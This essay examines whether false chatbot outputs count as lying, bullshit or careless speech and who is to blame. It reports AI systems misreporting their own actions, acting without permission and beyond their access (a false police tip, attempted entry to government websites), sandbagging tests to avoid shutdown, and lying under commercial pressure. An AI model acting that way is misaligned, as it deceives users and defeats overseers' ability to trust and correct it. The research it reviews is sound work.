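Evans and colleagues avoided relying on beliefs because they seemed hard to establish. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) have since offered a workable, if limited, substitute in *The MASK Benchmark*. They keep the usual definition of lying, including the intent to deceive, but treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to say otherwise.

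Their benchmark has 1,500 test cases, each about a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. The model first receives a "pressure prompt", a realistic task in which a false statement would serve some goal. The researchers then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. A second AI model identifies the position each reply takes, and software compares the positions. People who labeled 150 examples agreed with this automated procedure 86 percent of the time.

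Applied to Dr. Holt, who was never suspended, the method would give these results:

| Answers to neutral questions | Answer under pressure | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Never suspended | Suspended | Lie |
| Suspended | Suspended | Honest but inaccurate |
| Inconsistent | Suspended | No belief, so not a lie |
| Never suspended | Evasive | Evasion, so not a lie |
| Suspended | Never suspended | Lie, although the statement is true |

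The last row shows how much this concept differs from libel, which requires a false statement. A model could lie about Dr. Holt in this sense without harming anyone's reputation, or it could be honest and still ruin the practice.

Among ten prominent models, the share of cases with a lie ranged from 27 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 45 percent. Newer models have since replaced all ten, so the ranking is of historical interest. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The larger models knew more facts and, if anything, contradicted them more often under pressure, so a developer can't assume that a more knowledgeable model will be more honest. Ren and colleagues conclude that the better honesty scores probably come from design decisions and later training.

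The benchmark's weak point is intent. Ren and colleagues wrote test cases in which a false answer would plausibly mislead someone, but they don't test separately whether the model aims to mislead. They do report that models, when asked, acknowledged having lied. This is some evidence of intent, although a model could also reach that verdict by rereading the conversation, as an outsider would.

It also matters whom the model is addressing. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses the benchmark, describes its six kinds of pressure. In some, a user asks the model for disinformation or asks it to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. A user who requests a false press release and publishes it is deceiving the public, and the model is more like a ghostwriter. In another kind, private instructions give the model the true facts and encourage it to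 tell the user something else. That is much closer to ordinary lying, and it points to a human culprit. If the website's instructions contained Dr. Holt's clean record and told the assistant to steer patients toward clinics that paid for placement, whoever wrote them would be to blame.

*Can LLMs Lie?* looks for the difference inside the model. Its measure of lying is simple:

P(lying) = 1 − P(true answer | an incentive or instruction to lie)

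P(hallucination) = 1 − P(true answer)

The first formula works only for questions the model can otherwise answer, since ignorance also lowers the chance of a true answer. The researchers mainly studied Llama 3.1 8B. They told it to lie about the capital of Australia and translated its intermediate calculations into words. "Sydney" and "Melbourne" appeared in the translation before the reply began, while the model was processing the formatting markers between the question and the answer.

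The researchers then switched off some of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Switching off 12 of them reduced lying to the rate of ordinary errors. When asked for a made-up answer about Jeff Bezos, the intact model described him as a line cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads off, it described him as the founder of Amazon. The model's internal states during honest mistakes also resembled those for true answers more than those for lies. This is good evidence that "hallucination" and "lying" can name two different processes, rather than being milder and harsher words for the same one. But it comes from small models, and mostly from lies that the researchers had asked for.

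The salesperson test is more relevant to companies because nobody tells the model to lie. The model plays a sales agent and spends three rounds of conversation trying to sell a product with known flaws to a simulated buyer. The researchers could make the model more honest by adjusting its internal calculations, but it then sold less. This adjustment balanced honesty and sales better than rewriting the agent's instructions did, and it barely affected scores on a general knowledge test. A deployer may therefore be able to reduce lying with little effect on the model's general knowledge, but still have a commercial reason not to.

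### What laboratories mean by "deception"

AI companies rarely say that their models lie, but they test for "deception". TechRadar describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models sometimes deliberately did badly on a test when a high score might have led to their being shut down. The companies called such behavior "scheming". Wilson compared the research to planting a bomb and then taking credit for defusing it.

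By 2026, results of this kind could stop a model's release. In September, OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) interviewed Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, for the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model had shown more deception than its predecessor, in that it did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

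The wording grew stronger as the news spread. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quoted OpenAI's own phrase, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, summarized Jain as saying that the model did worse in two evaluations, one of them on reporting actions. Mariella Moon's Engadget headline, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026), gave deception as the only reason. Gangwar (2026) went furthest with the headline *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The article describes concealment and unauthorized actions but no cheating. Someone who read only that headline would think the model was dishonest but know little about what OpenAI had measured.

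Still, "deception" fits an agent's false report about its own work better than it fits a wrong birthday. An agent normally has a record of its steps in the text it is processing, so if it falsely reports running a check, it probably had the information needed to report truthfully. The report could be a mistake if the model lost track of a long task. But if training rewarded reports of success whether or not they were true, the false report would be a lie as Evans and colleagues define it, even if the model has no beliefs.

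### Which false outputs are lies, and who knew

Under the strict definition, the accusation against Dr. Holt was not a lie, because the assistant had no correct belief to contradict. A model also isn't lying when it repeats a myth it learned in training and would repeat to anyone. The semantic illusions that Kim and colleagues identified come closer to lying, because the model answers correctly when the question is worded differently, but nothing in the situation rewards the wrong answer.

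"Lying" fits best when a model reliably answers neutral questions correctly but gives a false answer to someone who will rely on it, because its instructions or training favor the falsehood. The dishonest sales agent is the clearest example. Flattering answers and false progress reports may also qualify, depending on what the model says when nothing is at stake. Even then, calling them lies means accepting a stable pattern of answers as a belief and a learned tendency to mislead as an intention. Those who accept neither may prefer the rival account in Scientific American, that chatbots produce bullshit.

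Suppose, though, that Dr. Holt's lawyers could prove the strict case. Their expert shows that the developer's model gave the correct record every time it was asked a neutral question, and accused Dr. Holt of fraud only when the website's sales instructions were in place. The lawyers could fairly say that the model "knew", but that wouldn't show that the developer did. A company ordinarily knows things through the people who work for it, and a chatbot is neither a legal person nor an employee. Perhaps nobody at the developer had heard of Dr. Holt. Actual malice depends on the defendant's state of mind about the particular statement, so a finding about the model's answers wouldn't prove it.

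Further evidence could close that gap. If whoever wrote the website's instructions wanted patients to believe something false, that person used the assistant to lie. If Dr. Holt wrote to the developer to complain, its staff could no longer say they were unaware. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes universal monitoring of the model's work inside the company, including its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. If a company monitored a public product this way, and an employee read an alert that an accusation contradicted the model's own reasoning, the company would know of the problem even without a complaint.

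Test results like those for GPT-6.1 Astra are less specific. They show a developer that its model sometimes misleads users, but do not identify any particular false statement. If OpenAI had released the model anyway, a claimant could have used the results to argue that the release was careless. It would have been much harder to argue that OpenAI knew a particular statement was false.

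## The case for calling it bullshit

To lie is to contradict what you believe, and the assistant that accused Dr. Holt had no belief to contradict. Calling its output bullshit doesn't require one. People who use that word object that the developer built a system to produce convincing text whether or not the text is true, so they fault the design as well as the sentence about Dr. Holt.

### Frankfurt's liar and bullshitter

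Harry Frankfurt published the essay "On Bullshit" in 1986 and reissued it as a book in 2005. He argued that a liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't bother. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* illustrates this with politicians. A politician who lies wants voters to believe something they know is false, whereas one who bullshits may have no idea what is true and only wants to seem competent.

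In a passage reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt writes that lies misrepresent the facts or the speaker's beliefs about them, whereas the bullshitter deceives people about "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to. For example, a student who talks confidently in class without having done the reading is trying to impress people while pretending to inform them. The student's remarks are bullshit even if they turn out to be correct.

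### The argument of Hicks, Humphries and Slater

Academics applied the word "bullshit" to ChatGPT within weeks of its launch. Crooked Timber's *What CHATGPT Reveals about the Collapse of Political/Corporate Support for Humanities/Higher Education* (2023) mentions teachers who wanted students to find out for themselves that ChatGPT is "a kind of bullshit generator". Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued for the label in a June 2024 journal article, *ChatGPT is bullshit*. The article had more than 400,000 reads within weeks, according to Times Higher Education.

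Hicks and colleagues define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. They call it "hard" if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, as the unprepared student does, and "soft" if not, as when someone talks just for the sake of talking.

They argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth, and so produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it has no intention of conveying the truth. If it has some, they come from its design, and its developers designed it to continue a text as a person plausibly would. Its aim would then be to convince, and truth would matter only where it helped.

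Hicks and colleagues raise an objection to their own view: a rock also has no intention of conveying the truth, yet nobody calls it a bullshitter. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces sentences that look like statements, and that its design makes those sentences persuasive.

Hard bullshit requires someone who intends to deceive, and Hicks and colleagues suggest two candidates. One is the user, such as a student who hands in a ChatGPT essay without caring whether it is accurate and wants the teacher to think an attentive person wrote it. The other is ChatGPT itself. Its developers refined it through a process resembling artificial selection, which some philosophers think can give a thing goals, and its goal would be to pass for a normal conversational partner. Hicks and colleagues admit that the case for ChatGPT depends on controversial views about the mind.

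They also apply the word to true outputs, because the same process produces both true and false ones. True sentences are often likely ones, so a chatbot will be right more often than chance, as will a skilled human bullshitter. Suppose the website's assistant gives Dr. Holt's correct address and then invents the suspension. "Hallucination" describes only the invention. If both statements are bullshit, the website's owner can't easily present the accusation as a rare malfunction in a service that otherwise informs people.

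Hicks and colleagues also expected the word "hallucination" to encourage the wrong repairs. It suggests that a model misperceives the world and that better sources should fix the problem, but early attempts to connect ChatGPT to search engines and mathematical software had disappointing results. That evidence is now weaker, because outside information corrected some confabulations in the later tests by Kim and colleagues.

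### From the journal to a magazine

The journal article deals with blame in a sentence or two, drawing on Benj Edwards's warning that companies might blame the model for its outputs. When Hicks and colleagues rewrote the argument for Scientific American, they made responsibility one of three reasons the word matters. They argue, first, that misleading terms give the public a wrong idea of how the technology works. Second, "hallucinating" encourages people to see a mind in the machine, like the Google employee who came to believe that a chatbot was sentient. Third, people who attribute agency to the program may stop blaming its users and programmers, a growing danger as health care comes to rely on such systems.

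The magazine version drops the distinction between soft and hard bullshit, and its current headline is "AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes". That headline has the same weakness as "ChatGPT lies" because it makes the AI the culprit. "Bullshit machine", also used in the article, is better in this respect because a machine has a maker who can be blamed. Hicks and colleagues report no experiment on whether either phrase changes whom people blame.

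### Measuring indifference to truth

Hicks and colleagues infer indifference from the way language models are built. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues at Princeton and Berkeley tried to measure it in *Machine Bullshit*. They compare what a model "believes" with what it claims. To estimate the belief, they put a statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and record the probability, from 0 to 1, that it gives to the answer "true". They then record whether the model claims in its ordinary reply that the statement is true. Over a set of statements, the Bullshit Index is

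BI = 1 − |r|

r = (μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it calls true, μ₀ is its average belief in those it calls false, σ is the standard deviation of all its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it calls true. The quantity r is a correlation between belief and claim. It is near 1 if the model claims what it believes, near −1 if it claims the opposite, and near 0 if its claims are unrelated to its beliefs.

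The table shows three ways a model could sort four statements into true and false when its beliefs in them are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Statements the model calls true | r | Bullshit Index | Accuracy if its beliefs point the right way | Accuracy if they point the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 (sincere) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 and 0.1 (lying) | −0.99 | 0.01 | 0% | 100% |
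| 0.9 and 0.1 (indifferent) | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

A low accuracy score therefore doesn't establish indifference. A sincere but badly misinformed model can get everything wrong and still have an index near zero, and so can a consistent liar. The indifferent model is more accurate than either. However, the index can't score a model that calls every statement true, because there are no "false" claims to compare, even though one might expect a bullshitter to agree with everything.

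Liang and colleagues also sort misleading text into four main types, adapted from work on human bullshit. The examples here are invented for the website's assistant.

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language with no substance | "Dr. Holt's practice is where care meets vision." |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement | "Some patients may have had concerns about Dr. Holt." |
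| Paltering | A literally true statement that misleads | "Dr. Holt's name appears in the medical board's records." (So does every doctor's.) |
| Unverified claim | A confident assertion without evidence | "The board suspended Dr. Holt for fraud." |

Only the last example is plainly a false statement of fact, which a libel claimant needs, but Dr. Holt could lose just as many patients because of the paltering.

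### What changed after training on human feedback

Liang and colleagues' main experiment examined training on human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly. In a simulated shop, an assistant helped a customer who wanted a particular feature, such as 5G in a phone. The researchers varied the information the assistant had about the cheapest of three products. In a third of the 3,600 scenarios, the information showed that the product had the feature. In another third, it showed that the product lacked the feature, and in the rest the assistant had no information either way. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B, a small openly available model, told the customer that the product had the feature.

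| What the assistant knew | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row is closest to Dr. Holt's case, since the assistant had no information to rely on. In the bottom row it had the correct information and contradicted it, which many people would call lying. Over a whole set of answers, the model had become much less responsive to the facts, and its Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Its beliefs, as measured by the multiple-choice questions, had not deteriorated as much. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted" to reporting the truth more than confused about it.

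After the training, customers gave more than 80 percent of answers the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48 percent. Paltering also rose by 57.8 percent, unverified claims by 55.6 percent, empty rhetoric by 39.8 percent and weasel words by 26.8 percent. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each type harmed the customer's eventual choice. The harm associated with paltering nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, and exceeded the harm associated with unverified claims, which stayed at a little over 0.5.

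These figures come from small models that the researchers had trained to please customers immediately, so they don't show to what extent commercial training has the same effect. The increases were also much smaller on a broader test with 2,400 scenarios and 100 kinds of assistant, where each type of bullshit rose by 8 to 10 percent. Another AI model labeled the responses. It agreed with the majority of human raters 70 to 90 percent of the time, but the raters barely agreed with one another about what counted as bullshit.

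A deployer can increase bullshit without retraining the model. When Liang and colleagues told assistants to serve both the user and an institution with its own commercial interests, all four types of bullshit increased. Unverified claims rose by about 26 percent in GPT-4o-mini and 27 percent in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both commercial models from 2024. Asking models to reason step by step before answering also increased empty rhetoric and paltering.

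The experiment supports calling some chatbot output bullshit, but it undermines the claim that all of it is. If every language model were wholly indifferent to truth, the index would have been close to 1 from the start and could not have risen by 0.285. Before the training, the assistant's output depended quite strongly on the information it had. A developer can therefore increase or reduce indifference to truth, which makes it more useful as a criticism of a company than if it were a fixed property of the technology.

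The index is less useful as evidence about a single sentence because it describes a pattern over many claims. An expert couldn't calculate one for the accusation against Dr. Holt. Like the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra, a high score would be better evidence of carelessness than of actual malice.

### The replies from philosophers

Many critics object that only something capable of caring about the truth can be indifferent to it. Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* raises the objection that Frankfurt was describing speakers, and ChatGPT isn't an agent. An article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, summarized in *When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"*, calls the label a category error. If that is right, "bullshit" has the same fault its supporters find in "hallucination".

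Hicks and colleagues can answer with their category of soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. But a rock also lacks that concern, so the definition excludes it only if we add that people designed ChatGPT to sound convincing. The argument therefore works best as a criticism of ChatGPT's designers. Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu had already taken this view in their 2023 Undark essay. According to Liang and colleagues, Bergstrom and Ogbunu define a language model's bullshit by its designers' intent because they think AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense. Liang and colleagues disagree and treat the model as an agent, with "effective" beliefs and intentions that they infer from its behavior.

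For Dr. Holt, the version about designers is the one that matters, because nobody can sue the model, but it also needs more proof. A developer that spends heavily on reducing false outputs isn't indifferent to the truth, even if its product still produces them, so Dr. Holt's lawyers would have to look at what the company measured, rewarded and ignored. Deployers can also be accused of indifference to the truth. *The Polite Liar* (2025) cites Sparrow and Flenady, who warn that universities adopting AI writing tools may make such indifference part of the institution.

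Fisher (2024) argues in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* that models can bullshit but don't have to. Fisher says a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, and that suitable guardrails can prevent this. An assistant that checked the medical board's register before mentioning a suspension would arguably not be bullshitting, even if the register contained a mistake. Fisher's view fits the evidence from Liang's experiments better than the claim that models always bullshit.

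Frankfurt's concept is also hard to apply to speech that doesn't state facts. Suppose Dr. Holt complained to the assistant and it apologized. People don't expect an apology to track the truth as an assertion should, so *Chatbot apologies* (2025) concludes that the apology isn't bullshit in Frankfurt's exact sense. A philosopher could widen the definition to cover insincere apologies, but it would no longer be Frankfurt's.

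Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, finds the theory incoherent and the rhetoric harmful. Routledge thinks that earlier replies, by Fisher, by Tigard, and by Gunkel and Coghlan, either missed the original argument or answered only part of it. Routledge also presents evidence that, in teaching, calling the technology bullshit undermines efforts to reduce its harms and hides its possible uses. A teacher or regulator can't use a word that condemns every output to separate a harmless summary from an invented accusation. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge asks instead for memorable names for specific kinds of bad output or use. The four types in *Machine Bullshit* partly meet that request.

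### Careless speech and a duty to tell the truth

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), three researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, come closest to turning the idea into a legal concept. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, they consider bullshit a helpful starting point but too sweeping a term for current models, because developers do steer them toward truth, along with helpfulness, safety and profit. They propose the term "careless speech" and attribute the carelessness to the companies, insisting that a model has no capacity for care and that its failings result from its provider's decisions.

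An answer to a factual question is careless speech if an average user would reasonably take it as authoritative and it contains errors or inventions, relies on a single viewpoint, omits vital context, gives no sign of uncertainty, lacks references, or misreports the sources it cites. An answer can therefore be careless even if every sentence in it is true.

The immediate harm is that someone is misinformed. The larger harm is gradual. Popular views crowd out minority ones and later models train on the errors of earlier ones, so shared knowledge gets worse. Wachter and colleagues are most worried about subtle mistakes that only an expert would notice. They set libel aside because existing law already deals with it, so the accusation against Dr. Holt is not the kind of harm they had in mind. A better example would be the same assistant giving thousands of patients a slightly misleading account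 of a treatment, with no single patient able to point to a loss.

They propose a legal duty to minimize careless speech. It would apply to providers of language models, whether general or built for one purpose, and to providers of commercial applications derived from them. In Dr. Holt's case, that would apparently include the developer and the website's owner, but not the user. Providers would have to bring their models closer to the truth, draw on a range of sources, report publicly on how they do so, and involve the public in decisions about contested subjects. A press release from the University of Oxford (2024) adds practical steps, such as disclosing training data and building fact-checking and confidence scores into outputs. In it, Wachter says current incentives favor reducing companies' liability and maximizing profit over making the technology more truthful.

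One objection to the duty is that somebody would have to decide what is true, as with the standard that Evans and colleagues proposed for negligent falsehoods. Wachter and colleagues reply that no single public or private body should have that role, and that their duty concerns how a provider investigates and justifies claims. This answer is reasonable for requirements such as showing uncertainty, which a regulator can check without ruling on the facts, but less convincing for the requirement to match the truth. Wachter and colleagues also concede that people can justifiably disagree about whether a given answer is careless. They answer the objection that the duty would restrict business by arguing that the law already limits commerce to protect public health and the environment.

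Enforcement would be harder. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the damage is cumulative and difficult to measure, so an individual would struggle to prove that a particular output caused a particular loss. A regulator would probably have to enforce the duty.

No court or legislature appears to have adopted the proposal. Wachter and colleagues surveyed European Union law and found duties of truthfulness for particular professions and sectors, but no general duty that binds the makers of language models. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot, but this disclosure does not indicate whether the chatbot's answers are accurate.

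The most promising precedent they found is a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Google's autocomplete had suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" when people typed a company chairman's name. Neither suggestion had any basis in fact, and Google's software had drawn both from other users' searches. The court still held that they infringed the chairman's rights, because users expect such suggestions to reflect a real connection and Google's own program had produced them. But Google had to act only after it learned of the problem. The proposed duty would apply before anyone complained, whereas under the German rule Dr. Holt would first have to discover the accusation, perhaps only after patients had begun to leave.

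## Whether human-like words shift blame away from companies

Wachter and colleagues proposed the term "careless speech", which puts the fault on the company instead of the machine. Other critics would drop every word that implies a mind, including all four words in dispute. They argue that such words encourage people to blame the AI system and excuse the company behind it. Experiments show that many people blame AI systems, but there is much weaker evidence that human-like descriptions make people blame the company less. None of the experiments compares the four words.

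### The proposal to describe what companies did

Taken literally, all four words apply only to things with minds, so anyone who thinks language models don't have minds can reject all four for the same reason.

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from an American think tank, argues for changing the language of laws and government contracts. It compares two accounts of the same event. An account in which a system "decided" leaves it unclear who should answer for the result, whereas one in which a company "configured, tested, and deployed a model with known limitations" lets the reader know whom to question and about what. The first account also treats producing an output and choosing to act on it as one step, although only people and institutions do the second.

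Requirements that use words about minds are also hard to enforce. A contract that requires a system to "see an apple" gives an inspector little to check, whereas one that sets the image conditions, required accuracy and tolerated errors can be tested. Brookings finds the same defect in "hallucination", which covers missing sources, unclear prompts, tampered training data and plausible text that nobody verified. These problems have different remedies and may be the fault of different parties. Statutes should therefore use verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank", keep "decide" for people and institutions, and name each party. For example, a law would name the contractor that runs the face-matching program, the developer that trained it and the threshold for a match, instead of using the phrase "AI verifies identity".

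*A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026) extends the argument to journalism and ordinary speech. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, object to headlines such as "AI Models that Lie, Cheat and Plot Murder". They would rather say that a chatbot "produced inconsistent outputs" than that it "changed its mind". They argue that a chatbot is a product and that its maker should be liable for harm, like the makers of other dangerous products.

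In Dr. Holt's case, "The chatbot hallucinated a suspension" might become "A website for finding doctors displayed a false statement that the medical board had suspended Dr. Holt. The website's owner had bought the model from a developer that never tested it for false accusations against named people." The second version is a much better guide to responsibility because a lawyer could try to prove or disprove every part of it.

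It also requires facts a reporter may not have. Companies rarely publish what they tested, as Williams and Tobin-Miyaji complain, so on the first day a reporter might be able to write only the first sentence. Some useful distinctions also depend on the disputed words. A reader who sees "false output" can't tell whether the model lacked the right answer or gave it reliably until the sales instructions were added. A writer can explain the difference without saying "lied", but it takes a paragraph.

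Plain language doesn't guarantee that a company gets the blame, either. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji themselves call hallucinations "an inevitability". Kalai and colleagues reject that view, but a developer could quote it in its defense. The defense would rest on a factual claim about the technology, so it would work just as well with "false outputs" in place of "hallucinations".

### The apology that xAI never made

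In January 2026, news organizations around the world covered the use of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualized images of women and girls without their consent. Several then reported that xAI was dealing with the problem. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026), an article for Tech Policy Press, traces how they came to report this.

Reuters had asked xAI for comment and received the company's stock reply, "legacy media lies". Its journalists also saw a post from Grok's account on X, which Grok had generated after a user asked it for a "heartfelt apology". The post expressed deep regret for an image of two young girls, admitted "a failure in safeguards" and stated that xAI was reviewing the matter. According to Ball, Reuters mistook the post for a fuller company statement, and other outlets adapted the Reuters story. Newsweek wrote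 in a headline that Grok "Apologizes", CNBC wrote in its headline that Grok was fixing its safeguards, and the Guardian wrote in a subheading that xAI was working to improve its systems. xAI had issued no such statement, and Reuters later amended its story and headline.

The writer Parker Molloy, who collected the headlines, called this kind of framing "a gift to tech companies". Readers were told that xAI regretted the images and was fixing the fault, when the company had only insulted the press. Nobody measured whether those readers blamed xAI less, but a prompt apology probably didn't make them blame it more.

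The headlines made two different mistakes, though. Newsweek and CNBC treated Grok as if it could apologize or repair itself. The Guardian named the company, as Brookings recommends, but attributed to xAI a statement it had never made. Avoiding human-like verbs would not have prevented the Guardian's mistake. The reporters needed to find out where the text came from. "Grok generated an apology at a user's request, and xAI would not answer questions" would have been accurate even with the word "apology" in it. The same confusion has reached the courts, where lawyers suing Google over copyright quoted Gemini's apparent admission about its training data.

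Ball admits that journalists at Tech Policy Press also took the post for an official statement. The habit is hard to break even for people who work at it. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, told Ball that an author has to search a draft for every use of "AI" and check that it isn't used as a noun.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

About six months later, an AI system sent a false statement directly to a public authority. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, filled out a form on a police website about unsolved murders, indicating that the sender might have information about one of the cases. Anthropic said the model had been assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The company notified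 the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*.

Two days later, Anthropic described a group of such incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The title attributes the actions to the model and calls them unintended, although "our evaluations" also refers to the company. One of the report's four categories is "Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

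Journalists used stronger language but similar grammar. Anderson's headline also makes Claude the subject. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, used the most human-like wording, describing the model as "Posing as a Person Who Might Have Information". *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) implies that the agents had a goal, whereas Anthropic had described unintended actions. That headline, however, concerned other incidents in the same report. CBS News was the most restrained, saying the police website received a tip "from Anthropic AI".

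None of these headlines uses "hallucinated", "confabulated", "lied" or "bullshit", and all of them name Anthropic. Someone who read Landymore's headline, which mentions furious police and an "Anthropic AI Model", is very unlikely to think that Anthropic was not involved. The sharper disagreement was about how serious the incident was. Anthropic saw minimal impact, while the police spoke of "real victims, grieving families", words that Fortune put in its headline for the Associated Press's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

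Two less noticeable phrases hide the company's role more. In the summary of Landymore's article, the subject of "didn't inform them for months" is the AI model, but informing the police was Anthropic's job. In the Associated Press story, Claude "was tasked with" its assignment, which leaves out who set it. A clearer version would be: "Anthropic had a model invent and perform tasks on real websites. The model sent the police a false tip, and Anthropic told them 81 days later." This is clearer because it adds two things that people at Anthropic did, even though the model is still the subject of "sent."

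### The "Dr. AI" study: making the machine the subject

There is good evidence that grammar can affect blame. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) cites an experiment in which people read about a restaurant accident. Some read that a Mrs. Smith "toppled the candle", and others that "the candle toppled". The first group blamed Mrs. Smith more and assigned her more financial liability, and a later team replicated the result.

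Petersen and Almor tested whether the same thing happens with AI. They gave students at the University of South Carolina a short story about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot from a company called Health A.I. that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people went to the hospital and one died. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, the company created the chatbot, and the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." Each student read one version and rated the responsibility of the company, the AI and the patients from 1 to 100. Excluding people who didn't finish or couldn't recall the story left 122 participants.

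| Party | Average rating, AI as agent (57 readers) | Average rating, AI as instrument (65 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The averages hardly differ, and the students assigned the company slightly more responsibility in the agent version, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They point out that averages are a poor guide here because the ratings bunched at values such as 0, 50 and 100. They therefore used a regression that depends only on the order of the ratings and accounts for each student's reported experience with AI.

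In that analysis, students with little experience of AI held the AI more responsible when the story described it as an agent (p = 0.032 for the interaction between wording and experience). Students also held the company less responsible in the agent version (p = 0.036), and this effect was stronger among those with more experience. Petersen and Almor conclude that describing AI as an agent is dangerous because it can lead even experienced people to hold companies less responsible.

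This is the most direct evidence for the critics' view, but it is fragile. The effect on the company appears in one statistical model but not in the averages, so it needs to be replicated. Because that model includes an interaction, its figure for wording alone may not describe the average reader. "Experienced" is also too strong a word for this sample, since half the students rated their experience at 10 or less out of 100. The two versions also differ in more than grammar, because only the agent version contains the word "error".

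### Joo's studies: giving the machine a personality

Minjoo Joo, a social psychologist in Seoul, went beyond grammar and gave the AI a character. Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports three studies that used online volunteers in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT launched.

In the first study, Joo showed 180 people three stories each, drawn from five based on real incidents, such as a photo program that labeled Black people as gorillas. Participants rated how much of a mind the AI had on a seven-point scale and divided 100 percent of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point of perceived mind, they gave the AI 3.8 percentage points more and the company about 3 points less. The study had no experimental manipulation, so this is only a correlation. People who are inclined to blame machines may also be inclined to see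 minds in them.

In the second study, Joo assigned 163 people to read different descriptions of an AI that had censored news or put high-status people first for COVID-19 vaccines. One group read only what the program did. The other also read that the AI was a tall 30-year-old man named Tay who liked hiking and coffee and had a dog. This time participants rated their blame for each party separately from 1 to 7. The human-like description raised blame for the AI by 0.66 points, a small effect (f² = 0.03). It didn't significantly change blame for the company, the programmer or the government, which if anything tended to rise.

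In the third study, 101 participants again divided 100 percent of the responsibility, for a story in which an AI showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Some read that the AI was called "Tony", could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar, while others read about an unnamed algorithm. Participants assigned more responsibility to Tony than to the unnamed algorithm (d = 0.35, or about a third of a standard deviation), and less to the company when the AI was Tony (d = −0.34).

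The method of measurement may explain why blame for the company fell in the third study but not in the second. Suppose someone rates how much blame each party deserves on a scale of 1 to 7, and gives the company 6 and the AI 2. Asked to divide 100 percent of the blame between them, this person would give the company 75 percent. If a description of Tony's guitar raises the AI's rating to 3, the company's share falls to 67 percent because the two shares must total 100, even though the company's rating is still 6.

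Another problem is that Joo used one-sided tests in the third study, which are easier to pass because they count a difference in only one direction. The results were p = 0.04 for the AI and p = 0.045 for the company. Two-sided tests would roughly double these figures and put both above the usual limit of 0.05. A one-sided test is defensible for the AI, because Joo had predicted that it would get more blame, but harder to defend for the company, because Joo had not predicted which of the other parties would get less.

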